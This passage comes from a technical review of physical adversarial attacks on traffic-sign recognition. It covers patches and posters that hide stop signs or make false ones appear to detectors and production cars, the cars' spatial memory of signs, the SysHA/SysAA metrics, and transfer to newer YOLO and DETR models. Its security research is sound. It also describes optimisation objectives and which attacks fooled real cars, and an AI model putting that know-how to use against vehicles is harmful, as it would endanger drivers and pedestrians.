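The 2023 driving study used a simulated car and publicly available detectors. The same five researchers and a new colleague then drove four production car models past signs carrying newly computed patches from the same three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. Wang and colleagues reported the results in a September 2024 preprint and presented them at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Only 2 of 30 combinations of patch, car and sign worked. The team suspected that the cars' memory for signs was a major reason, so it designed two new measures of success based on this idea and used them to rescore the attacks on old and newer detectors.

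### Rebuilding the attacks for production cars

In the team's preliminary check under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE roughly matched their published success rates, and SIB exceeded its own. The original results are therefore unlikely to have come from one lucky print or video. But the check also repeated the favourable distances, so it provides little evidence of how the attacks perform under other conditions.

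The team computed new patches for the cars. For stop signs, it used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO as surrogates. For 25 mph speed limit signs, it trained both types of model on ARTS, a dataset of US traffic signs. Every patch in the car test was a transfer attack because the team had no access to the cars' own models.

### Four cars on a parking deck

Wang and colleagues name five car models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They tested four and included the other as a decoy to protect the manufacturers. Car 1 recognizes only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognize only speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognizes both, for a total of five sign functions. Testing each function with three attacks and two surrogates gives the 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

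The drives took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at the structure's 5 mph speed limit. Each began about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car could detect a plain sign.

The team could not see the detectors' frame-by-frame output, so they judged each drive by the car's display. A speed limit appears there only when the car is halfway past the sign, because the new limit starts there. A stop sign has to appear before the car passes it. The attack succeeds if the display fails to show the sign when the driver needs it. With plain signs, the display was right in all 15 drives, so ordinary misses cannot inflate these results.

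The two successful patches, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, each hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three drives. When the surrogates were swapped, both attacks failed on this car every time. Changing the surrogate changes the pattern but presumably not the layout of the stickers, so Car 2 seems to have reacted to the pattern itself and not just to a partly covered sign. Neither attack hid the 25 mph sign from Car 2.

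The overall success rate is 2/30, or 6.67%. Wang and colleagues call this almost an order of magnitude lower than 51.6%, the mean of the transfer rates in the three original papers. This comparison overstates the drop, because 51.6% is a share of video frames and 6.67% is a share of complete drives. If a patch hid the sign in half of all frames, a slow car would still have hundreds of frames in which to detect the sign, so the patch's success rate in the car test would normally be zero.

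An attacker who could print and try all six patches would have defeated one of the two stop-sign functions and none of the three speed-limit functions.

Three drives per combination is a small sample, since a patch that fools a car half of the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. However, it would also produce a mixed result in three out of four sets of drives, and none of the 30 sets was mixed. Intermediate success rates therefore seem to have been rare in these conditions, although three drives in the same place and similar light are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues say that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because the results within each never varied, and that they could not carry out the 30 or more repetitions that might have changed this. They also point out that earlier studies had tried each attack on a car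 only once.

FTE failed on all four cars, although Jia and colleagues had fooled a 2021 car with it. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the earlier test closely. They used stickers instead of a reprinted sign, tested US signs, and trained their surrogates on different data. Jia and colleagues tested only one unnamed car, so their success could not establish that FTE works on every car and sign, and the new failure shows that it does not.

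The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is hard to justify, because the team added up the sales of all five brands, including the decoy, and assumed that one model represents all the models a brand sells.

### How the cars remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the team found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory much longer than an ordinary tracker, which holds it for a few seconds. To test this, they parked each car, held up a plain sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid it. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the place where the sign had been.

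Car 2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the speed limit after passing the spot, although the sign had been gone for up to a minute. They did this in every run, even when the sign had been visible for only one second. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation because the car clears the sign when it reaches a certain place rather than after a set time.

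Car 1 no longer had the stop sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the experiment. It may still keep signs in memory for a few seconds, as an ordinary tracker does.

Spatial memorisation makes hiding attacks harder, because a car that detects the sign for one second at any point of the approach will display it at the right time, even if the patch works for the rest of the approach. The same design helps appearing attacks, since a single false detection stays in memory until the car has passed the location.

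### SysHA and SysAA

Wang and colleagues used this argument to define two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack would succeed on a whole drive, and SysAA does the same for an appearing attack.

Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector first finds a plain sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest detection that the car will memorise. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains

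$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate on stretch $j$, a hiding attack has to succeed on every stretch, and an appearing attack has to succeed on at least one:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

In practice, researchers measure success in $n$ distance ranges of their own choosing, such as six ranges of 5 metres. Each range then stands for $m/n$ stretches, and its success rate $f_i$ enters the product with that exponent:

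$$SysHA = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad SysAA = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

If a stretch spans several ranges, the team uses the average of their success rates.

For example, a sign might be visible for five seconds to a car that needs one second to memorise it, and an attack might succeed 50% of the time in each of five equal ranges. The usual average success rate is then 50%, both for hiding a sign and for making a false one appear. But the chance of hiding the sign in all five ranges is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and the chance of making a false sign appear in at least one is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%. With two ranges, the figures would be 25% and 75%.

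Wang and colleagues also prove that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when both attacks have the same success rates in every range. Intuitively, succeeding at least once is never harder than succeeding every time. However, the formula guarantees this only if the approach lasts at least as long as $t$, which holds at all the speeds and distances they tested.

The parked cars memorised a sign after one second, but the team tried no shorter display, so the real value of $t$ may be much lower. The published scores are averages over values of $t$ from 0.05 seconds (one frame at 20 frames per second) to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

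### The old attacks on their own detectors

The team printed stop signs with all three attacks and tested them outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 metres. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The white-box columns show results for each attack on the detector from its original paper. The transfer columns show averages over six other detectors: YOLOv8, the transformer detectors YOLOS and DETR, two versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, and Mask R-CNN.

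| Distance (m) | RP2, white-box (YOLOv2) | SIB, white-box (YOLOv3) | FTE, white-box (YOLOv5) | RP2, transfer | SIB, transfer | FTE, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 | 36.4 | 20.7 | 29.2 |
| 5–10 | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 36.4 |
| 10–15 | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 | 29.6 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| 15–20 | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 | 46.0 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| 20–25 | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
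| 25–30 | 100 | 100 | 74.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 38.9 | 35.7 |
| SysHA | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 |

On their own detectors, RP2 falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it may not be appropriate to call these attacks effective against a complete system, even when the attacker knows the detector. That seems fair for RP2 and FTE, but it is too harsh for SIB, which the team estimates would keep a stop sign off the display in almost half of all drives.

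SIB's 45.1% also depends heavily on $t$. For a car at 30 mph, applying the formula directly to the distances in the table gives SIB about 70% if the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, 50% if it needs half a second, and 0.1% if one frame is enough. The published score is an average over these cases, not a success rate for any particular car.

RP2's drop from 56.8% to 6.6% has a different cause. Most of it comes from removing misses that the patch had not caused, and only the rest from the cars' memory. RP2's figures match those of the 2023 driving study to the decimal in every range, so they almost certainly come from the same recordings. In those recordings, YOLOv2 missed the plain sign about as often as the patched one beyond 10 metres. The 56.8% average was therefore mostly ordinary misses, and correcting for them leaves about 14%. SysHA is much less sensitive to such misses because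 it multiplies across ranges. A range in which the detector misses every sign contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the product unchanged, and a plain sign that YOLOv2 always finds at close range would score zero.

Ordinary misses matter less for SIB and FTE. If the detectors found plain signs as well as they did in 2023, they would have missed an average of about 18% (YOLOv3) and 2% (YOLOv5) of them between 0 and 30 metres, so the patches would account for most of SIB's effect and nearly all of FTE's.

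These two attacks did far better than they had in 2023. In the driving study, YOLOv3 had detected the SIB sign in every frame between 5 and 15 metres. With the rebuilt attack, it missed the sign in 57% of frames between 5 and 10 metres and 82% between 10 and 15. The earlier test reused the original attack images, while this one re-optimised them, so the earlier result had made SIB look much weaker than it is. But largely the same people re-optimised FTE in both studies, on the same type of detector, and its average over the first 30 metres still rose from about 12% to 47.5%. The light, print, camera and exact weights may all have differed. Results for the same attack can evidently differ by a factor of four without a change in the detector's version. That difference is as large as many of the gaps that later authors attribute to newer detectors.

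### Transfer to newer detectors

Averaged over the three attacks, the six other detectors missed the patched sign in 39.1% of frames, and the average SysHA was 12.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the 39.1% as very similar to the original papers' average of 51.6%. The averages are fairly close, but RP2's rate rose from 18.9% to 42.6%, while SIB's fell slightly from 46.1% to 38.9% and FTE's fell from 89.8% to 35.7%. FTE's original rate came from detectors trained on the same sign images as the surrogate, so a drop on other detectors is not surprising. RP2's rise is harder to reconcile with the idea that newer detectors are no longer vulnerable to old attacks.

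The table has no transfer results for a plain sign, so the detectors may have missed some of these signs even without a patch, especially far away, where DETR in particular is weak. This is unlikely to explain all the misses. Within 10 metres, the six detectors still missed the patched signs in about 30% of frames on average, even though a stop sign is large at that distance and the detectors in the 2023 study found a plain one in every frame.

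Wang and colleagues publish only averages over the six detectors, so their table does not show whether YOLOv8, YOLOS or DETR resisted better than the older designs. The averages do suggest, indirectly, that the six behaved very differently. If each detector had missed the signs at the average rate, SysHA would be roughly 3% to 4% for every attack, but the published scores are three to four times as high. This happens when an attack works almost all the time on one or two detectors and rarely on the rest, because SysHA is a product and is high only when an attack succeeds consistently. For example, a patch that always hides the sign from one of the six detectors and never from the other five has an average SysHA of 17%.

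RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores in transfer than on their own detectors, which is odd, since a patch should work best on the model it was computed on. One possible reason is that a target detector often misses the stop sign with or without a patch. Results for each detector, with a plain sign for comparison, would show whether this is the case.

Results for single detectors exist for SIB's appearing attack, a poster designed to make detectors report a stop sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline for a new attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They pasted the pattern supplied by the SIB team into 1,000 street and everyday photographs at random sizes and angles. YOLOv3, which the SIB team had used to compute the pattern, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of cases.

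| Detector | Reports a stop sign |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 98.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% |
| DETR | 4.3% |
| YOLO11 | 3.0% |
| SSD | 1.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5% |

The mean over the seven detectors other than YOLOv3 is 5.4%. Detector age does not explain the differences. SSD is older than YOLOv3 and almost never detected a stop sign in the poster, while YOLO11, the newest model in the list, detected one more often than YOLOv4 or YOLOv5 did. The poster's pattern is specific to YOLOv3. Wang and colleagues measured a much higher transfer rate of 31.7% for SIB's appearing attack, but they used printed signs and a partly different set of detectors.

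### How the new measures change the ranking of attacks

SIB's hiding attack looks stronger than its appearing attack by the usual averages, succeeding in 87.1% of frames versus 29.1% on the detector each attack was made for, and 38.9% versus 31.7% when transferred to other detectors. The SysHA and SysAA metrics reverse the order. The appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1% on the original detector, and 64.2% and 12.4% in transfer.

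The choice of measure also affects how much a technical improvement appears to help. SIB introduced nested adversarial examples, a method for making one pattern work at several distances. Adding this method to RP2's appearing attack raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the attack already succeeded in every frame between 5 and 10 metres without it.

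Both measures describe what the car displays, which can differ from what it does. A hiding attack fails under SysHA if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, even when it is too late to brake. The SysAdv patch from the 2023 driving study would have a SysHA of zero, because YOLOv5 always detected the sign between 5 and 10 metres away, yet the simulated car overran the stop line every time at 35 mph. SysHA suits speed limit signs, because the limit applies only from the sign onwards, but it understates the danger of hiding attacks on stop signs. The car test does too, because a stop sign that appeared on the display one metre before the line would have counted as a failed attack.

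SysAA has the opposite weakness. Ma and colleagues put the SIB poster into a driving simulation, and the car did not stop for it in any of ten runs. They attribute this to the detector recognising the poster only from about 15 metres, which left too little time to influence the car's decision. One successful stretch can be enough to put a false sign on the display, but it has to come early enough to make the car stop.

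### Does memorisation explain the failures on the cars?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low success rate on production cars. As evidence, they point out that SysHA lowers transfer rates on open detectors to about 13%, close to the 6.67% they measured on the cars.

The results for individual cars give little support to the idea that spatial memorisation is the main obstacle to these attacks. No patch ever fooled Car 1, which showed no spatial memorisation, while two patches fooled Car 2 every time even though it has it. One car without memorisation is too small a sample to refute the idea, but something else must have protected Car 1, perhaps a better detector or one that differs more from the surrogates. Memorisation also cannot explain why Car 2 missed the stop sign but not the speed limit, since it memorised both kinds of sign equally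 well.

Car 2's failure is more striking because this car remembers a sign after detecting it for one second. The approach from 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph, so the two patches must have kept the car from recognising the stop sign almost continuously, from the point where it would normally detect one until it had passed. Memorisation does not protect against a patch that works at every distance, because the car never detects the sign for long enough to remember it.

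The close match between 13% and 6.67% is probably a coincidence, because the team calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph but drove the cars at 5 mph, and speed makes a large difference in its formula. Suppose a car detects a plain sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to memorise it. The approach lasts about 18 seconds at 5 mph and three seconds at 30 mph. A patch with an 80% chance of success in each second would then hide the sign for the whole approach in 2% of drives at 5 mph and 51% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 combinations that failed on the parking deck might therefore have worked in traffic, although motion blur at higher speeds could also weaken a patch.

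The formula also treats the stretches of road as independent. Suppose a patch works under clouds but fails in direct sun, and half of all drives take place in each. Its success rate is 50% on every stretch, so the formula predicts that it hides the sign on 3.1% of drives, when it actually does so on half. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, because the light, the print and the viewing angle change little during one approach. The car results look more like the dependent case, since every combination either always worked or never did. With dependent stretches, hiding attacks would succeed more often than SysHA predicts, and appearing attacks less often than SysAA predicts.

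The logic of the argument remains well supported. A hiding attack has fewer chances to succeed against a car that keeps detected signs in memory than a frame-by-frame test suggests, and three of the four cars do this. How much this contributed to the 28 failures is unknown, because the display does not show whether a patch hid the sign for 95% of the approach or for none of it. This could be tested by parking Car 2 at several distances from a patched stop sign and checking on its display where the detector still recognises the sign. If it recognised the sign at only one or two distances, memory would be the likely reason for a failed attack, whereas recognition at every distance would mean that the patch had never transferred to the car's detector.

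The low attack success rate on production cars is therefore only weak evidence that their detectors are robust. The cars faced a stricter test than the detectors in the early papers, with each drive counted as a single success or failure, and the patches were computed on other models. The team reported the weakness in Car 2 to its manufacturer.

### An appearing attack on two more cars

If memorisation helps appearing attacks, they should work well on production cars. A 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the parking-deck test, fits this prediction. Their attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a poster that looks like a logo or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a chosen sign. They computed posters on YOLOv5 for two signs, a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two cars from leading brands past the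 posters, ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. To keep one run from affecting the next, they moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear.

The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of the drives. The difference from 6.67% does not measure the effect of memory alone, because DiffSign is also a newer type of attack that transferred far better than SIB in the team's tests on open detectors, and the cars and signs were different. Ma and colleagues did not drive the same cars past an SIB or FTE poster, so their results do not show how much of the 97% comes from the new method and how much from the easier task.

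They also argue that memorisation would raise DiffSign's success rate for stop signs at night from 47.8% of frames to 100% of drives. They did not test this on a car, and one of their two cars could not recognise stop signs.

Ma and colleagues also tried to rebuild FTE from its paper for their comparison, but they gave up on measuring its effectiveness because the paper omits the settings for the simulated views.

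## 2025–2026: sign attacks built for current detectors

Li and colleagues showed YOLOv8 a 2018 pattern, which does not test an attacker who computes a new one. Four newer studies computed new patterns. In one, a poster computed on YOLOv5 made YOLO11 and DETR report a stop sign in most frames. There is much less evidence that hiding attacks work on current detectors. The new hiding patches that worked well when printed were tested only on YOLOv5 and older models, while those tested on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12 were only digital and had a modest effect.

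### A poster that YOLO11 detects as a stop sign

DiffSign's posters made the displays of two production cars show false signs. Ma and colleagues create the attack images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a text prompt appears. The prompt describes a stop sign with some features replaced, for example with a painted ghost in place of the lettering. A program pastes the picture into a street scene and runs YOLOv5 on it. It then changes the generator's starting noise and one of its text inputs so that the next picture gets a higher stop-sign score. RP2 and SIB instead adjust the pixels of a pattern directly.

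The program minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \max(0,\; T - p_c)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the stop-sign score of one of the $k$ candidate boxes that overlap the poster most, and $T$ is the detector's confidence threshold. $L_d$ reaches zero once all these boxes score at least $T$. $L_s$ uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, to keep the picture close to the ghost and away from the word "STOP".

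In a digital test, the attack fooled YOLOv5 in 82.2% of images. Without $L_d$, it succeeded in only 0.9%, so the generator's pictures hardly ever fool the detector unless the program optimises them against it. Leaving out $L_s$ raised the rate to 88.6%, but the posters often contained the word "STOP", and a person would take them for real signs.

For the physical test, the team printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. On YOLOv5, the 5 km/h poster succeeded in over 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop-sign poster reached 85.4% in sun and 74.7% under cloud.

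The team then ran other detectors on footage of the stop-sign poster, filmed from straight ahead on a sunny day. YOLO11 detected a stop sign in 81% of frames, DETR in 99% and Faster R-CNN in 100%, compared with 92% for YOLOv5. YOLO11's rate was at least 87% in every range up to 20 metres, then 41% between 20 and 25 metres and 62% between 25 and 30. YOLOv4, which is older than YOLO11, had the lowest average, at 64%.

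A detector that misses small signs makes a hiding attack look more effective than it is, and an appearing attack such as this one look less effective. YOLOv4 detected the poster in only 17% of frames beyond 25 metres, and Ma and colleagues suspect that it has trouble with small objects. Footage of a real stop sign at the same distances would show whether YOLOv4 resisted the poster or could not detect signs that far away.

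DiffSign transfers far better than SIB. In the same digital test, DiffSign's poster fooled YOLO11 in 84.4% of images, compared with 3.0% for SIB's. One likely reason is that DiffSign's posters share real features with the sign. When the team removed the lettering from the prompt, the posters still fooled the detector in 82% of images, although people recognised only 19% of them as stop signs. Removing the octagonal shape lowered the detector's figure to 62%, and removing the red colour lowered it to 69%. A picture that keeps the red octagon therefore exploits features that any stop-sign detector has probably learned, whatever its architecture.

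The attack on the speed limit sign can start from a picture of the real sign and replace the number with a robot. That version succeeded in 82.5% of digital images, compared with 14.6% for posters generated without such guidance.

Resemblance is probably not the whole explanation, because posters without the sign's shape, colour, text or pattern still succeeded in 54% of images. Ma and colleagues say they do not understand why the attack transfers so well. Still, YOLO11's 81% is better evidence that it mistakes sign-like pictures for signs than that it shares YOLOv3's weakness to SIB's noisy patterns.

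DETR detected the printed poster in 99% of frames but the digital one in only 42.0% of images. The backgrounds might explain the gap. The digital test pasted posters into everyday photographs, many of which presumably show places where no stop sign belongs, and an implausible background might lower the score of a detector whose attention covers the whole image. The team did not test this. Distance does not seem to be the reason, since DETR still detected the printed poster in 97% of frames beyond 25 metres. The printed result comes from one viewing direction in one kind of weather, so 99% is not a general rate for transformer detectors.

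In a driving simulation, the car stopped for DiffSign's poster in all ten runs but never stopped for SIB's. The detector recognised DiffSign's poster from up to 30 metres away, about twice as far as SIB's, which gave the car time to stop.

### Hiding a stop sign on command

An appearing attack is easier than a hiding attack, especially against a car that retains a single false detection. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also attempted hiding. It uses a printed pattern computed so that the detector finds a stop sign until the attacker adds a trigger, which can be an object beside the sign or coloured light on it. The attack targeted older detectors, namely YOLOv3, YOLOv5, EfficientDet (a one-stage detector) and Faster R-CNN.

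The printed pattern worked well on YOLOv5 at short range when the trigger was a traffic cone. Between 2 and 4 metres, the detector missed the sign in 95.1% of frames with the cone present and detected it in 97.3% of frames without the cone. The sign, the print and the camera were the same in both conditions, so ordinary misses can explain very little of the effect. The miss rate with the cone fell to 76.6% between 6 and 8 metres and to 50.5% between 8 and 10.

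These results show that YOLOv5 is still vulnerable to a newly computed hiding pattern, but the attack succeeds mostly when the car is too close to the sign for this to matter much in traffic. Even at 25 mph, a car has to detect the sign from about 10 metres away to stop in time. The cone also has to be very near the sign. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time with the cone within 5 cm and 51.5% at 15 to 20 cm, and the cone had a negligible effect beyond 30 cm. A cone on the road below an ordinary stop sign would be much farther away.

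The digital tests used a frisbee as the trigger instead of a cone, and the patterns transferred only moderately between detectors. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 succeeded in about 88% of images on YOLOv5 itself, 46.9% on YOLOv3 and 30.9% on EfficientDet. An attack counted as a success only if the detector missed the sign with the trigger present and found it without the trigger, a stricter definition than most hiding studies use.

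In the light version, the detector should recognise a printed sign when it is unlit, miss it under one colour of light and classify the same print as a traffic light under another. Jiang and colleagues shone a flashlight with green and orange filters on a print 50 cm square and filmed it at 4 and 9 metres. All three conditions held in 45.5% of frames on YOLOv3, 48.7% on YOLOv5 and 36.7% on Faster R-CNN.

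A hiding rate is hard to extract from this experiment. Attacks with one colour of light succeeded in 96% to 99% of frames on the three detectors, and attacks with the other in 59% to 69%. The results table lists the higher figures under hiding, but the description of the set-up pairs the colours with the opposite goals, and two tables of the digital results also disagree about the goals. The higher figures also conflict with the stated definition, which counts a frame only if the detector recognises the sign without the light. YOLOv3 did so in 84.4% of frames, so a rate of 98.9% is impossible under that definition.

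The light version almost never worked in daylight. On YOLOv5, all three conditions held in 48.7% of frames at twilight but in only 0.1% at about 2 pm, when the flashlight was too weak against the sunlight. At night the figure was 3.6%, mainly because the detector recognised the unlit sign in only 7.0% of frames. The table lists a hiding rate of 73.1% at night, but if the detector misses the unlit sign in 93% of frames, the coloured light may have made the sign easier to detect.

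### When a patch lowers confidence

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured only how much a printed patch lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign, whereas the light experiment counted frames in which the detector failed. The team used a small research car, the Quanser QCar, and trained YOLOv5 on images that match its camera. To make these images, they cut signs out of GTSRB, a collection of German sign photographs, pasted them onto backgrounds filmed by the car and reproduced its lens distortion.

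The team computed the patches on YOLOv5m, a medium-sized version, and tested printed copies on the smaller YOLOv5n, which ran on the car. The attack had to transfer between models, but both had the same training data, which favours transfer. An image generator produced the patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. With the car and the sign both stationary, the team recorded each combination of patch, size, position and distance for 15 seconds.

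At 30 cm, the detector's mean confidence in the plain sign was 0.78, and the large patches lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 90 cm, the same patches changed mean confidence by at most 0.013. The lowest mean for any patch type and size was about 0.40, with a large patch at 38 cm.

The published averages don't show whether the detector stopped detecting the sign. A steady score of 0.40 would count as a detection at the 0.25 threshold Jia and colleagues used for YOLOv5, but not at 0.5. The mean also covers three positions on the sign and every frame of each recording, so a mean of 0.40 could come from scores that stayed near 0.40 throughout, or from scores of 0.80 in half of the frames and zero in the rest. D'Urso and colleagues report neither a threshold nor a miss rate, so their results can't be converted into an ASR.

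The study included plain white and black squares of the same sizes as controls, which most sign attack studies lack. Large plain squares lowered confidence at 30 cm by 0.27 and 0.23, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for the computed patches. Most of the effect of a large patch therefore comes from covering the sign. At 60 cm, the large black square did better than any of the three computed patches.

The best evidence that the computed pattern itself matters comes from the small patches. At 30 cm, they lowered the confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while plain squares of the same size had almost no effect. From 38 cm onwards, the computed patches had almost no advantage over plain squares. D'Urso and colleagues conclude that such drops in confidence can significantly affect the car's navigation, but the car did not drive in this experiment, and they leave braking tests for future work.

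### Loss of mAP and attack success rate

In *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, Sya’ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo computed patches with full access to YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, and then tested them on YOLO11x, YOLO12x and two smaller YOLOv8 models. The whole study is digital.

Their method starts from simple hand-drawn sketches, such as a star or an aeroplane, that could pass for graffiti. One network alters the sketch to mislead YOLOv8, and a second is trained to distinguish the patched image from a real photograph. The training objective also penalises changes to the original sketch. The program places the patch on the part of the sign that most affects YOLOv8's prediction and adjusts the patch's brightness with the method from REAP. The test set contains 176 images of Indonesian traffic signs.

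The paper reports an "attack success rate" of 8.02% on YOLOv8x and 9.85% on YOLO12x. These figures are the relative loss of mAP:

$$\frac{mAP_{\text{clean}} - mAP_{\text{patch}}}{mAP_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{0.885 - 0.814}{0.885} = 8.02\%$$

The mAP here is averaged over ten overlap requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The drop in mAP can be much smaller or much larger than the share of signs the detector misses, as two invented cases with 100 signs show.

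In the first case, a patch lowers the score of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.2, and there are no false alarms. Average precision depends on how correct and false boxes rank against each other, and the correct ones still rank first, so mAP does not fall. But at a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector misses all 100 signs, so the frame-level ASR is 100%.

In the second case, the patch doesn't change the scores but shifts the boxes, reducing their overlap with the signs from 0.92 to 0.72. The boxes now meet five of the ten overlap requirements instead of nine, so mAP falls by 44%, from 0.9 to 0.5. A driver would notice nothing, because the detector still finds and correctly labels every sign. The ASR is zero at the usual minimum overlap of 0.5.

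An 8% loss of mAP therefore doesn't mean that the patch hid 8% of the signs, and comparing it with the 63.5% of frames reported for RP2 would be meaningless. Recall gives a better idea of how many signs the detectors missed, so the table below lists miss rates, calculated as one minus the published recall.

| Detector | Access | Loss of mAP | Missed without patch | Missed with original sketch | Missed with computed patch |
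|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | White-box | 8.0% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| YOLOv8m | Transfer | 6.8% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| YOLOv8n | Transfer | 12.1% | 2.3% | 10.8% | 15.1% |
| YOLO11x | Transfer | 4.3% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| YOLO12x | Transfer | 9.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 16.4% |

The two measures rank the detectors differently. YOLOv8m lost less mAP than YOLOv8x but missed more patched signs. The miss rates are approximate because YOLO's standard evaluation program reports recall at the threshold that best balances it against precision, and that threshold can change from one test to the next. The rates also combine undetected signs with mislabeled ones, since a wrong label counts as a miss of the true class.

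The computed patches raised the miss rate by 6 to 16 percentage points. The smallest patch in REAP raised it by 11 to 18 points on Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO. The patches, signs and thresholds differ, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that YOLOv8 and its successors are either immune or especially vulnerable to small patches.

Sya'ban and colleagues call the result on YOLO12x strong transfer because the patch lowered its mAP more than that of YOLOv8x, the model the patch was made for. Nearly all of the difference came from the unaltered sketches, which lowered mAP by 3.9 points on YOLO12x and 2.5 on YOLOv8x. The computed adversarial changes had about the same effect on both models, lowering mAP by a further 4.7 points on YOLO12x and 4.6 on YOLOv8x. YOLO12x is apparently more sensitive to any drawing on the sign.

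The attack was also deliberately limited, because the patch had to stay close to an innocent-looking sketch. The most effective patches were those the 24 survey participants found least natural. A bold pattern like RP2's bars, computed on YOLOv8x without this restriction, might be far more effective. The 11.1% miss rate is therefore not an upper limit on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

### What remains untested on current detectors

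The table lists the main results of the four studies. The last column uses four different measures, so only numbers that use the same measure can be compared.

| Study | Detector tested | Access | Medium | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, stop-sign poster | YOLOv5 | White-box | Printed, 0–30 m | Appearing | 92% of frames |
| Ma and colleagues, stop-sign poster | YOLO11 | Transfer | Printed, 0–30 m | Appearing | 81% of frames |
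| Ma and colleagues, stop-sign poster | DETR | Transfer | Printed, 0–30 m | Appearing | 99% of frames |
| Ma and colleagues, stop-sign poster | DETR | Transfer | Digital | Appearing | 42% of images |
| Jiang and colleagues, cone | YOLOv5 | White-box | Printed, 2–10 m | Hiding | 95% of frames at 2–4 m, 51% at 8–10 m |
| Jiang and colleagues, frisbee | EfficientDet | Transfer | Digital | Hiding | 31% of images, with the sign detected when the trigger is absent |
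| Jiang and colleagues, coloured light | YOLOv5 | White-box | Printed, 4 and 9 m | Hiding and misreading | All conditions met in 49% of frames at twilight, 0.1% by day |
| D’Urso and colleagues | YOLOv5n | Transfer | Printed, 0.3–0.9 m | Hiding | Mean confidence lower by up to 0.36 |
| Sya’ban and colleagues | YOLOv8x | White-box | Digital | Hiding or misreading | 8.0% loss of mAP |
| Sya’ban and colleagues | YOLO11x | Transfer | Digital | Hiding or misreading | 4.3% loss of mAP |
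| Sya’ban and colleagues | YOLO12x | Transfer | Digital | Hiding or misreading | 9.9% loss of mAP |

None of the four studies tested a printed hiding patch on a detector newer than YOLOv5. None tested RT-DETR, open-vocabulary detectors (which find objects described in text) or driving models that process both images and language. DETR, which is transformer-based, dates from 2020. Sya'ban and colleagues also describe YOLO12x as transformer-based, but it was tested only with digital patches.

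The earlier tests of printed patches by Wang and colleagues on YOLOv8 and by Constant and Boonthum-Denecke on YOLO11 do not fill this gap. They used patches computed on other models, so they do not measure what an attacker with access to the new detector could do.

Quaranta's drone study suggests that such an attacker would have some success, since patterns computed on YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 reduced detection on both. To test this on traffic signs, researchers could run RP2 or SysAdv on a current detector, print the result and film it from the path of a passing car. For comparison, they would also need to film a plain sign and a sign with blank stickers of the same size.

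## 2024–2026: tests of architecture and training data

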